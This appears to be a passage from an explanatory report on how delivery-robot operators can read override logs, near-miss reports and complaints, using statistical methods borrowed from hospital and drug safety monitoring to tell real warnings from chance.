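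Interventions that involve no steering do not affect the share, however often they happen. Approving a crossing, or stopping a robot just before it hits someone, adds nothing to the assisted distance. The share also depends on what counts as an intervention. According to the headline of Rojas's article, remote staff steer the Seoul robots through "every crosswalk". If that were true and Woowa counted the steering, the robots could cross no more than one narrow road per kilometre.

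A delivery completion rate doesn't show how often people took over, because a delivery that needed ten takeovers would still count as completed if the food arrived. NVIDIA, which supplies Serve's chips, reports on its *Robotics and Edge AI* page that Serve completed 99.8% of more than 100,000 deliveries.

A robot can also achieve a low rate by doing very little. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) tested seven navigation systems on a simulated delivery robot, with 100 runs each. They counted how often the robot tipped over or hit things so hard that a person would have had to rescue it. Four of the results show the problem:

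| System | Runs needing rescue | Delivered on time | Rescues per on-time delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP | 9% | 0% | No on-time deliveries |
| CANVAS | 20% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Nav2 with GPS | 22% | 46% | 0.48 |
| Nav2 with a prebuilt map | 33% | 43% | 0.77 |

NavDP needed the fewest rescues of the seven systems because it barely moved. It ran out of time in 91% of its runs, but would still rank first if the systems were judged by rescues per run.

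### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Woowa reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one-eighth of their level when the service began in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of robots each supervisor oversees rose from two or three to more than 20. Interventions may have fallen because the robots improved, the routes became easier, or the supervisors are noticing fewer problems.

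Easier routes are probably not the main reason. Woowa extended its delivery radius from 1.5 km to about 2.5 km, which nearly tripled the area, and the average trip became 17% longer. The new streets could still be wider and quieter than the old ones. The baseline is also uncertain, because the robots drove only 56 km on their own in the launch month, which is fewer than 60 deliveries even at one kilometre each.

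The robots have probably improved. Woowa updates the robots' maps with data from daily deliveries, including roadworks. Kim Byung-oh, the head of its robotics lab, says that the newest model has a rear camera to cover a blind spot behind the robot (전 (2026), in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). He also says that Woowa is still trying to reduce the last 1% of driving that needs a person.

The supervisors' work also changed. They used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them a task when a robot needs intervention. A supervisor who divides their attention evenly between three robots can watch each for 20 seconds a minute, but with 20 robots this drops to three seconds. Waiting for alerts makes more sense than trying to watch 20 screens, but supervisors will probably miss any danger the system does not detect.

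As with near-miss reports, the count depends partly on the people:

logged overrides = (moments that needed one × share noticed) + unneeded overrides

Here is how the log could improve without any change in the robots:

| Invented fleet, 30 days | 3 robots per supervisor | 20 robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that needed an override | 100 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 90% | 60% |
| Needed overrides | 90 | 60 |
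| Unneeded overrides | 60 | 10 |
| Logged overrides | 150 | 70 |
| Missed moments | 10 | 40 |

Logged overrides fall by more than half while missed moments quadruple. Nothing in Woowa's figures suggests this happened in Seoul, but an override rate alone could not rule it out.

To find out, staff could review a random sample of unaided driving from before and after the change and count the moments when somebody should have stepped in. They could also compare overrides with automatic near-miss flags, as they can with staff reports. If overrides per kilometre fall but flags do not, supervisors are probably missing more. Staff should also separate overrides the robot requested from those a supervisor began, since a new alert system can almost eliminate the second kind.

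Even a real improvement may not extend to rare dangers. Woowa's robots have driven more than 40,000 km on their own in total (변, 2026, *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*). A fault that occurs once every 50,000 km on average would have a 45% chance of not appearing in 40,000 km.

Rojas reports that a new navigation model from Serve, announced in December 2026, cut supervisor interventions by a third in early use and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. The model replaces hand-written rules with behaviour learned from camera and laser data. Rojas is not a fully reliable source for the details, since the article puts Serve's robots in 150 US cities, while Scott reports more than 150 neighbourhoods in 20 cities.

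The article also does not give the unit for the one-third cut. If a robot goes 50% faster and needs help just as often per hour, its interventions per kilometre fall by a third. Speeds rose that much only in crowded places, so this could explain only part of a one-third cut per kilometre across the whole fleet. A robot that is 50% faster also has 2.25 times the kinetic energy, and its supervisor has less time to react. Serve would need to show that the remaining interventions had not become more serious.

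### What happens when overrides become a target

A sensible override usually looks unnecessary afterwards, which is a problem if a manager sets a target for fewer overrides to cut costs. Suppose a needless stop costs the invented operator 50 cents in lost time, and hitting a pedestrian costs $20,000 on average. On cost alone, a supervisor should stop the robot whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 40,000 (0.50 ÷ 20,000), even though nearly all of those stops will prevent nothing.

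A supervisor with a target for fewer overrides has a reason to delay taking over. In two seconds, a robot travels 3 metres at 1.5 m/s and 10 metres at 18 km/h. The supervisor can also improve the figures without affecting safety, by logging a takeover as advice or by leaving a stuck robot for a field worker to free by hand. Managers can meet the target by closing the hardest routes, for example, which may be a good decision but does not make the robot better at driving.

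California's experience with self-driving cars shows how much a published count can depend on choices like these. The state required companies testing the cars to report their *disengagements* each year, meaning the occasions when the technology failed or a test driver had to take control for safety. Each company had to decide which takeovers met that description. Companies also tested on different roads, so when journalists ranked them by miles per disengagement, the rankings partly reflected differences in routes and definitions.

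A low disengagement rate did not guarantee safety either. Cruise reported one of the lowest rates in California for 2022, but in October 2023 one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. The reports also covered only testing, so they became less informative as companies moved to commercial service. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed rules that focus on specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. These categories still need careful definitions, but they are more useful to a regulator than the total number of takeovers.

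A robot operator could follow the same approach by setting targets for the causes of overrides, such as halving the number of times robots get stuck at a particular crossing. This gives engineers a specific problem to fix, whereas a target to halve overrides gives supervisors a reason not to intervene. Managers who want to judge supervisors should count missed overrides as well as unneeded ones, and never penalise a stop that was reasonable at the time.

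### What patterns can mean

Overrides that recur in similar circumstances often share a cause. If supervisors keep correcting robots at one corner, whatever the software version, the map may be wrong there. If overrides rise everywhere after an update, the likely cause is a *regression*, meaning the new software does something worse than the old version. If only robots with the new software have trouble, and only at one corner, engineers should look for a conflict between the update and the map.

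A supervisor who overrides more than colleagues may need training, but their shifts need checking first. Suppose every supervisor in the invented fleet makes 10 overrides per 1,000 crossings in the evening and four in the daytime. One supervisor handles five evening crossings for every daytime crossing, and a colleague does the opposite. Their overall rates are nine and five per 1,000, although they would act identically in any given situation. Low rates need checking too, because the supervisor with the fewest overrides may be the one who misses the most situations that need one. Operators can use control charts to test whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

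These comparisons miss any correction that nobody logs. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) describe how much of this unlogged work they found in two districts of Seoul. They spent more than 120 hours there, interviewed staff at 15 businesses and talked to over 30 people who regularly shared the streets with robots.

Field workers in ordinary clothes followed the robots with controllers, though the robots seemed to travel alone. The workers adjusted routes and speeds, and hid in nearby buildings during deliveries, coming out only if a customer had trouble. In the morning they drove the robots manually to their waiting places. An operator could easily leave such driving out of its figures. If staff in the invented fleet drove each robot 100 metres to its waiting place and 100 metres back, that would be 1% of its daily 20 km, more than Woowa's entire figure of 0.8%.

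Shop staff also loaded the robots, split large orders between several of them, and phoned when one was late. Some stopped accepting robot orders at busy times. A restaurant that switches off robot orders every lunchtime has found a serious problem with the service, but the operator's override log will show no trouble during that hour. Kim Byung-oh told 전 that a service that created new work for shop owners would not be a good one, and that Woowa was checking for this before expanding to ordinary restaurants.

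People on the street also learned to prevent trouble. A delivery worker moved his cart aside at lunchtime because he knew that two robots would be coming. One shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle blocked a robot, the robot waited until someone moved the bike. Moving a bicycle changes the street, not the robot, so it isn't strictly an override, but it can hide the same fault. If the delivery worker changes jobs, the robots may start getting stuck there, and an engineer who looks for the cause in the latest update won't find it.

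People who regularly deal with the robots, such as guards, cooks and couriers, often know what is wrong. A security guard told the researchers that the robots could not see sideways and that "Corners are the problem". He may be mistaken about the sensors, but an engineer could test his claim in an afternoon. An operator should ask these people what they do to keep the robots moving. A field worker could also spend one day a month at each busy site and write down every push, every moved obstacle and every refused order.

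### When corrections become training data

Operators can use overrides to improve the driving software directly. The computer saves the robot's sensor data and the supervisor's action. Engineers then use a form of *imitation learning* to train a model to take the same action in similar situations.

Corrections are valuable because they show how to recover. A skilled person who drives a robot along a sidewalk rarely lets a wheel slip over the kerb, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of getting back from there. A model trained only on such recordings may make one small mistake, find itself in an unfamiliar position and then make worse ones. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) worked out how quickly this can grow. If the model has a chance ε of a mistake at each of *T* steps, the expected total cost can grow in proportion to

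ε × T²

If a model is trained on corrections in the situations it gets into, and it can recover from a mistake, its total error grows roughly in proportion to ε × T, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps. If it is trained only on flawless driving, the error can grow in proportion to ε × T². For a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake over 100 steps, the two expressions give 0.1 and 10. These are worst-case figures that leave out constants, but they show why an hour of corrections can be more useful than an hour of flawless driving.

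In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, described a method called RECAP that trains robot arms on human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who take over remotely. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. These gains can't be attributed to the corrections alone, since the robots also learned from the other two sources.

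The CostNav experiment trained models on complete human drives rather than corrections, but it shows how closely a model can copy the people who train it. Drivers steered a simulated robot remotely for about 41 hours and were told to drive smoothly so the food would not spill. CANVAS, one of the models trained on these drives, learned the drivers' pace and smoothness. It never ran out of time, and it spoiled the food in 10% of runs, compared with 29% for Nav2 with GPS. A test on a real robot gave a similar share of on-time deliveries. But good human data is not enough by itself, since four other models trained on the same drives delivered on time in 10% of runs or fewer.

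A model trained on overrides can also copy supervisors' bad habits. In the invented example of supervisors who park waiting robots close to the kerb, each supervisor blocks a ramp now and then. A model trained on their commands could spread the habit to every robot in the fleet. Supervisors who override more often also have more influence on the model. If one of 12 supervisors makes five times as many overrides as each of the others, that person supplies 31% of the corrections. A very nervous supervisor could make the whole fleet stop too readily, which is dangerous when a robot is halfway across a road.

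Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, warn that people who collect training data may have an incentive to favor quantity over quality, and note that most datasets contain only successful outcomes. An operator that follows this practice could train the robot on the supervisor's recovery and discard the failed attempt that came before it.

Engineers should therefore remove or correct overrides that reviewers judged to be mistakes, and limit how much any one supervisor contributes. They also have to account for the delay before an override. A supervisor may need a second or two to notice a problem, so the robot's error appears in the recording before the override begins. If the training data treats those seconds as normal driving, the model will learn the mistake along with its correction. A stop command is even harder to learn from, because it shows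 that something was wrong but not what the robot should have done. The supervisor may need to add that by hand, for example by drawing the path the robot should have taken.

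## How can a real warning be told from chance?

A *signal* is a pattern in the reports that is unlikely to be due to chance and deserves investigation. To look for one, staff have to divide the number of events by exposure, because a growing fleet has more events of every kind even if the robots drive no worse.

A near contact is a near miss in which a robot almost touches a person. The invented fleet's 100 robots drive 14,000 km a week and have two near contacts per 10,000 km, an average of 2.8 a week. If the operator doubles the fleet with equally good robots, staff should expect 5.6 a week. Eight or more in a week would be very unusual for the smaller fleet, but the larger one would have that many in about one week in five.

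Counts and rates can move in opposite directions, so a count alone can mislead. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving self-driving cars with the 23.4 million miles that such cars had driven in California. Incidents per month rose very slightly, while incidents per million miles fell. Neither trend was clear enough to rule out chance, and some of the incidents happened outside California, so the figures do not prove that the cars became safer.

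### How unusual is a bad week?

If events happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a week follows the *Poisson distribution*. For an average of *m* events, the chance of exactly *n* is

P(n) = e⁻ᵐ × mⁿ ÷ n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. For the invented fleet, m is 2.8:

| Near contacts in a week | Chance of at least this many | How often it happens by chance |
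|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | Every 2 weeks |
| 5 | 15% | Every 7 weeks |
| 6 | 6.5% | Every 15 weeks |
| 7 | 2.4% | Every 41 weeks |
| 8 | 0.8% | Every 123 weeks |

A week with five near contacts comes along every month or two by chance, so a rise from two one week to five the next is weak evidence that the robots have become worse. Eight in a week is a reasonable point at which to investigate, because the chance of such a week is 0.8% if nothing has changed. The chance that nothing has changed, given such a week, is a different figure because it also depends on how common real faults are.

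The Poisson distribution assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate, and a robot fleet can easily break both assumptions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which reviews statistical methods for self-driving cars, warns that software updates and changing surroundings can do this. For example, one snowy day could produce six near contacts across the city. Staff can check the assumptions by comparing the variance of past weekly counts with their average, which should be about equal if the assumptions hold. If the variance is twice the average, bad weeks are more common than the table suggests, and the alarm threshold should be raised.

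### Watching 40 things at once

An operator will want to watch more than near contacts. Suppose staff track 40 categories, such as blocked ramps, late braking and tipped robots, and each has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm in any week. They should expect 40 × 0.008, or 0.32, false alarms a week, which would lead to about 17 needless investigations a year.

Staff could demand stronger evidence from every category. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 10%, they would divide 10% by the 40 categories and investigate only results with less than a 0.25% chance of arising at random. This method, the *Bonferroni correction*, limits false alarms, but its strict threshold will delay the discovery of some real faults.

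The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict because it limits the average share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent them all. Staff rank the 40 results from least to most likely to arise by chance. For a limit of 10%, they compare the top result with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the next with 0.75%, and so on. They then investigate everything down to the last result that falls below its threshold. If the four most unusual results have chances of 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 3%, staff would investigate three categories, compared with one under Bonferroni.

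*Dynamic early identification of hip replacement implants with high revision rates* applied the method to British records of artificial hips from 2004 to 2012, testing many brands every quarter. It identified three poorly performing brands of hip socket, and two combinations of socket and ball, before the national registry did. The analysis was retrospective, so nobody acted on the earlier warnings.

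Watching only a total for the whole fleet would avoid this problem, but it could hide a warning from one site. *Accounting for failure*, a study of the regulation of English hospitals, reports that most of the data covered whole hospital trusts, so good results at one site could hide problems at another. In the invented fleet, near contacts at one badly mapped crossing might rise from one every ten weeks to one a week. That tenfold increase would raise the fleet's weekly average only from 2.8 to 3.7, which is hard to notice.

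### Finding a slow drift

An alarm that goes off at eight near contacts in a week is based only on that week's count, not on earlier weeks. If near contacts settle at six or seven a week, the alarm may stay silent for some time even though the robots have clearly become worse.

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

S = max(0, previous S + count − k)

The "max" means that S never falls below zero, so a long good period can't build up a credit that would hide a later problem. The reference value *k* lies between the normal rate and the rate that staff want to detect. For Poisson counts it is

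k = (bad rate − normal rate) ÷ ln(bad rate ÷ normal rate)

The k for detecting a doubling from 2.8 to 5.6 a week is 2.8 ÷ 0.693, or 4.04. S then tends to fall by 1.24 a week at the normal rate, until it reaches zero, and to rise by 1.56 a week at the doubled rate.

Suppose the next five weeks bring these counts, and staff investigate when S passes 5:

| Week (invented fleet) | Near contacts | Calculation | S |
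|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 4.04, so zero | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 4.04 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.96 + 6 − 4.04 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.92 + 7 − 4.04 | 5.88 |
| 5 | 6 | 5.88 + 6 − 4.04 | 7.84 |

The chart raises the alarm in week four, although no week reached eight.

The value of 4.04 is right only for a week of 14,000 km. If the distance varies, staff should subtract about 2.9 for every 10,000 km driven. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes a version of the chart for yes-or-no outcomes, which staff can update after every crossing instead of every week. For detecting a rise from 1 near contact per 1,000 crossings to 2, k is about 0.0014, so each crossing without a near contact lowers S by about 0.0014 and each crossing with one raises it by almost 1.

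### Where to set the limit

The limit of 5 is only an illustration. A lower limit catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Statisticians describe this trade-off with the *average run length*, the average time before the chart raises an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. The invented fleet would have these averages, with S starting at zero:

| True average per week | Alarm at 8 or more in one week | Cumulative sum, limit 5 |
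|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (no change) | 123 weeks | About 240 weeks |
| 4.2 (50% higher) | 16 weeks | About 12 weeks |
| 5.6 (doubled) | 5 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The cumulative sum gives about half as many false alarms and still detects both increases sooner. It detects a doubling only about half a week sooner, though, so an operator that cares mainly about sudden, large changes could reasonably keep the simpler alarm.

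StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained*, an online guide, suggests three limits instead of one. Staff should be watchful after a yellow alert, investigate after an orange one and respond immediately to a red one. On average, a false yellow alert occurs every 20 observations, a false orange one every 50 and a false red one every 100. These defaults suit a single chart, but an operator with 40 charts, each updated weekly, would average two false yellow alerts a week and a false red one every two and a half weeks. Staff would soon stop responding immediately to red alerts.

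Staff can also choose the limit by simulation. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, did this for German hospitals:

1. They simulated 100,000 runs of patients at the normal failure rate.
2. They calculated the chart for each run without any limit and noted the highest value it reached.
3. They chose the limit that only an acceptable share of the runs exceeded, such as 1%.

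Most of the resulting charts for small hospitals, which had only about seven relevant patients a year, gave no alarm within a year even when the simulated care had become worse. A hospital with two delivery robots would also have too few records to detect problems reliably. It would do better to pool its records with other sites that use the same robot model and software.

R Documentation's *pois.cusum.crit.L0L1* describes a function that calculates both k and the limit from the two run lengths the user wants, so an operator does not have to work out the mathematics.

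### What the alarms turned out to be

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that has used such charts since 2007 to track deaths in English hospitals across 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. There were 154 hospital trusts, so chance alone would produce at most about 19 alerts a year, but the system produced about 90.

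Most of the alerts therefore had some cause, but it was not always poor care. The regulator asked hospitals to investigate 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013. The hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases, and thought failings might have affected patients in 25%. They found problems with the coding of records in half of the cases. The 69% is hard to interpret because nobody did the same reviews at hospitals without an alert, and a careful reviewer can find some care to improve in most sets of patient notes.

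A robot operator's records will contain labelling errors. If a new clerk starts labelling every stopped robot as a blocked ramp, the chart for blocked ramps will rise even if ramps are blocked no more often. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn babies' health, recommends checking the accuracy of the data before investigating anything else. For robots, that could mean watching video of ten recent events, which takes less than an hour.

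The English system was also slow, taking a median of 15 weeks from when a chart crossed its limit to when the hospital received a letter. A robot operator collects its own data every day, so it has no good reason to wait that long.

### When events are too rare to count by the week

A weekly chart is of little use for the invented software fault that strikes once in 50,000 km, or every 25 days for 100 robots. Most weeks would show zero. Staff can instead measure the distance between events, and *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes several charts for doing so. If the rate is steady, the chance of a gap shorter than *x* is

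1 − e^(−x ÷ average gap)

A single gap between events is weak evidence. At the normal rate, a gap has only a 1% chance of being shorter than about 500 km, a quarter of a day's driving. Waiting for several events makes the test more sensitive. Three events would normally take 150,000 km, or 75 days. The chance of all three happening within 21,800 km, or 11 days, is also about 1%, and a real fault could plausibly produce that pattern.

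When distance is a poor measure of exposure, staff can chart the number of deliveries or crossings between failures. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* recommends a similar chart for anaesthetists. The count does not restart each month, so it can reveal a change sooner than monthly percentages. In the paper's example, a chart of the gaps between failures showed a trend that a chart of percentages from the same data did not.

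### Complaints without exposure data

Staff often do not know how many people had a chance to complain. They may know that robots running the new software drew 60 complaints, but not how many pedestrians those robots passed. Drug regulators similarly receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, dealt with this by comparing shares of reports. For robots, the *proportional reporting ratio* would be

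(share of the new version's complaints that concern the hazard) ÷ (share of other versions' complaints that concern it)

Suppose 12 of the 60 complaints about the invented fleet's new version are about blocked ramps, compared with 20 of the 400 complaints about other versions. That is 20% against 5%, a ratio of 4. With so few complaints, the true ratio could plausibly be from 2 to 8.

Evans and colleagues treated a result as a signal if it had at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the version made no difference. The new version had 12 complaints about blocked ramps when about four were expected, which gives a chi-squared of about 18. These complaints meet all three criteria.

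When the researchers applied these criteria to 15 new drugs in Britain, they found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method detects real problems. Another 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and only the other 17% needed further investigation. The European Medicines Agency has also used the ratio to screen its database of reports.

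The ratio does not measure risk, however. Suppose the old version receives five complaints a month about ramps and 95 about other things. The new version still receives five about ramps but only 20 about other things, because engineers have fixed many other problems. The ratio is again 4, although the robots block no more ramps than before.

### How the ratio can mislead

The new version may also be running in a different place from the others. Say the operator released it only in the city centre, where ramps are crowded. Of the 400 complaints about other versions, 80 came from the city centre, and 16 of those were about ramps. That is 20%, the same share as for the new version, so the ratio within the city centre is 1 and the apparent signal disappears.

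*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the World Health Organization's database of drug reports. The polio vaccine had 36 reports of stunted growth, compared with 11 expected. But most people who receive the vaccine are small children, the group in whom doctors look for stunted growth. Among children under two, there were 34 reports, compared with 31 expected.

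Publicity can create a false signal. Up to 1998, the same database had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent study claimed a link, it received 42 such reports, when fewer than one was expected.

A new complaint form can also create a false warning. If the operator adds a tick box for "blocked ramp" in the week that it releases new software, people who would previously have written "robot in the way" will tick the box. Nearly all complaints about the new version will come through the new form, so the share that mention ramps will be higher than for the old version even if the robots behave as before. Staff should compare the two versions over the same weeks and through the same form. If every robot received the update at once, they can't make that comparison and will have to recode a sample of older complaints by hand to match the new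 form.

Publicity can also hide a real signal. Suppose a campaign like the Chicago petition adds 100 blocked-ramp complaints, all about the older robots in the invented fleet. Blocked ramps then account for 24% of complaints about the older robots (120 of 500), up from 5%, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 0.8 even though the new version has not improved.

This happened with venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and a rare form of muscle breakdown. Statins, a known cause of the condition, accounted for so many of the reports that the signal for venlafaxine did not appear until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the signal appeared in 2003.

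It is less certain how often publicity affects reports. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*, describes how officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared drug signals with and without reports that came from lawsuits. About 4% of the signals became visible only when the officials left those reports out. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* compared reports on 31 drugs before and after an official safety warning. Reports increased for 11 drugs and fell or stayed the same for 20. An operator therefore should not dismiss a rise in complaints just because a robot was in the news. It can plot complaints by day to check whether the rise began before or after the story.

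### Joining the three records

Complaints, near misses and overrides are more useful together, but adding them up counts some events two or three times. Staff can join the records like this:

1. Give each new record an event number, then search for other records from the same place at about the same time, for example within 30 metres and 15 minutes.
2. Compare the robot, the hazard and the description. If these leave any doubt, watch the video.
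3. Put records of the same event under one number, and add the software and map versions from the robot's log.
4. Count events, not records, by place, version and hazard.
5. Note who first noticed each event, and whether one record led to another.

Suppose the invented fleet normally has 15 events a month involving blocked ramps. This month, staff find 12 complaints, 14 overrides and four near-miss reports about ramps. If these were 30 separate events, the chance of seeing that many at the normal rate would be less than 1 in 1,000. But when staff join the records, they find that the reports describe only 19 events. At the normal rate, there is an 18% chance of 19 or more events in a month, so this month's count is not unusual.

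Coco attributed a cluster of its robots in Chicago to a single deployment error, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Every robot would have had its own log entry, and any number of residents could have complained, but the cluster counts as one event in a test of how often such errors happen. The number of robots and complainants should be used to assess how serious the event was.

Counting related reports as if they were independent can exaggerate a warning, as one drug safety case shows. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports linking docetaxel, a cancer drug, with a loss of pleasure in life, compared with 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of those listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss and "discomfort". They probably came from a single lawsuit. Without them, there were 67 reports, fewer than expected.

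Records from different sources need to be joined carefully because apparent matches can be false. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) compared five years of patient complaints at a London hospital group with staff incident reports. A search by patient initially matched 909 complaints to staff reports. After reading them, the researchers discarded more than half, including 363 that concerned a different event and 107 that belonged to another patient, often one with the same name. Two complaints about the same corner on the same evening may likewise concern different robots.

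The researchers found 446 events that both patients and staff had reported. Staff reports with a matching complaint were 5.8 times as likely to be classified as a "Serious Incident". Patients also reported more harm than staff did. Of 78 events that patients described as causing major harm or death, staff had recorded 69% as near misses or as causing little or no harm. A robot operator should therefore look first at events that appear in more than one record, and keep the severity rating from each.

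### Why independent records count for more

Suppose a complaint chart and an override chart for one crossing each have a 5% chance of a false alarm. A real fault would set off each chart 60% of the time, and staff believe 1 crossing in 100 has a fault. If one chart gives an alarm, the probability of a fault rises from 1% to about 11%. If both give an alarm and the charts are independent, it rises to about 59%.

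If the second alarm happened only because of the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 11%. In the invented case of the blocked kerb ramp, the supervisor reversed the robot because the woman in the wheelchair had phoned. The complaint and the override both come from her call, so they count as one piece of evidence. Van Dael and colleagues found that patients' concerns had prompted 28% of the matching staff reports. A shared circumstance, such as a street festival, can have the same effect by increasing both complaints and overrides.

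Staff should not be reassured when only one source records a problem. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) examined 498 injuries that doctors had found by reading patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals. Complaints, legal claims and staff reports together covered only 18 of them, or 3.6%. Just one injury appeared in both a complaint and a staff report. If robot records overlap as little as this, an operator that investigated only events with two sources would miss nearly all events.

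### When one event is enough

All these tests need several events, but operators cannot wait that long with some dangers. GovTech reports that when one of Coco's robots broke the glass of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026, the company said it was its first such collision in more than a million miles. A chart cannot show a trend from one event, but the next such crash could injure someone behind the glass.

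A single event can also disprove an assumption. Serve's chief executive told the GRASP Lab's source that when one sensor fails, the others usually make up for it. In Serve's shelter crash two days earlier, all three sensors failed at the same time. If each sensor missed a glass panel once in 1,000 times and the failures were independent, all three would miss the same panel once in a billion times. One such failure is therefore strong evidence that the sensors share a weakness, perhaps clear glass in dull light.

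An operator should therefore investigate any event of high potential severity without waiting for a statistical test. It should decide in advance which events qualify, so that nobody can argue afterwards that one was probably a fluke. The list might include a robot that enters a road against the signal, keeps moving after it touches someone, or does not respond to a stop command. Estimates of how likely an event was to end in injury, like those made for nuclear precursors, can help staff decide what to include.

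*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which BMW's automated driving system follows, gives an example. If frequent emergency manoeuvres, in which the car brings itself to a safe state, could be dangerous, a dedicated team analyses every one across the whole fleet, day and night. This is practical only while such events are rare. An operator that lists every close pass for review will have no time left for the important events.

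Detailed reports of less serious events can also justify an investigation. In 2009 drug safety experts identified sensitivity to sunlight as a possible side effect of montelukast, an asthma drug, from only 16 cases. Even in the much larger database of 2024, there are slightly fewer reports of this reaction with montelukast than expected. But the 16 cases came from eight countries, and in 15 montelukast was the only suspect drug. In four the problem went away when the patient stopped taking montelukast, and in two of those it returned when the patient started again. The equivalent for a robot would be a fault that disappears when engineers restore the old software and comes back with the new version. Two robots that behave like this in a closed yard are better evidence than a ratio based on hundreds of complaints.

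### What a clean record proves

Coco and Serve reported a handful of incidents in Chicago for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles. Even if they had reported none, the true rate could still be fairly high. With a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no events in *d* miles is e^(−r × d). This falls to 5% when r × d is about 3, so

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ distance without an event

After 30,000 miles without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3 in 30,000 miles, or 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who may otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has had a complication. The invented fleet would cover that distance in 24 days. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 miles, it would have an event about every eight days, and a fleet of 2,000 robots would have two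 or three a day.

By the same formula, robots have to drive 3 million miles without a given type of collision to show that it happens less than once in a million miles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) takes this rule from ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, and warns against extending a test that has failed. Suppose a collision happens during the 3 million miles and the operator extends the test to 4.74 million, which would have been enough if it had planned from the start to allow one collision. A robot that is exactly at the limit of one collision per million miles now has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%, and it keeps rising if the operator extends the test again.

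After its shelter crash, Coco had recorded one such collision in a little over a million miles. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 180,000 miles to 1 in 40 million. The company called the crash "rare" and "isolated", and it may have been, but one event is not enough to confirm that.

These limits assume that the operator hears about every event. If people report only one in ten, 30,000 miles without a report provides no more evidence than 3,000 miles of complete records, and the upper limit becomes one event per 1,000 miles. The distance also has to be relevant. Miles driven with old software are weak evidence about a new version that recognises objects differently, and miles on residential streets without bus shelters are no evidence of how a robot handles glass.

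## How does a warning become a controlled change?

A signal protects people only after someone changes the robots, their maps or the way people run them. A hasty change can itself cause harm, so operators use *change control*, a procedure for proposing, assessing, testing, approving, releasing and checking every change.

In the invented fleet of 100 delivery robots, the operator releases a new map on 3 May. Over the next 30 days, staff combine the complaints, overrides and near-miss reports and count 27 events in which a robot blocked a kerb ramp, when 15 would be normal. The chance of 27 or more at the normal rate is about 1 in 300. Twelve of the events happened at nine crossings where the new map had moved the robots' waiting point, and those crossings had no such events in the month before. One of the twelve involved the woman in a wheelchair who had to wait in the road.

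### Triage and containment

Staff first decide how urgent the signal is, which hospitals call *triage*. They should go by potential severity, because a blocked ramp that hurt nobody will otherwise end up behind a broken lid. The invented operator has these deadlines:

| Worst plausible harm | Limit the danger within | Finish the cause analysis within |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 2 hours | 10 days |
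| Minor injury, or repeated loss of access | 1 day | 30 days |
| Damage or nuisance | 1 week | 60 days |

The ramp events belong in the top row because a car could have hit the woman. An event occurs at one of the nine crossings every two and a half days, so a two-week delay would mean five or six more. A fleet of 2,000 would have 20 times as many.

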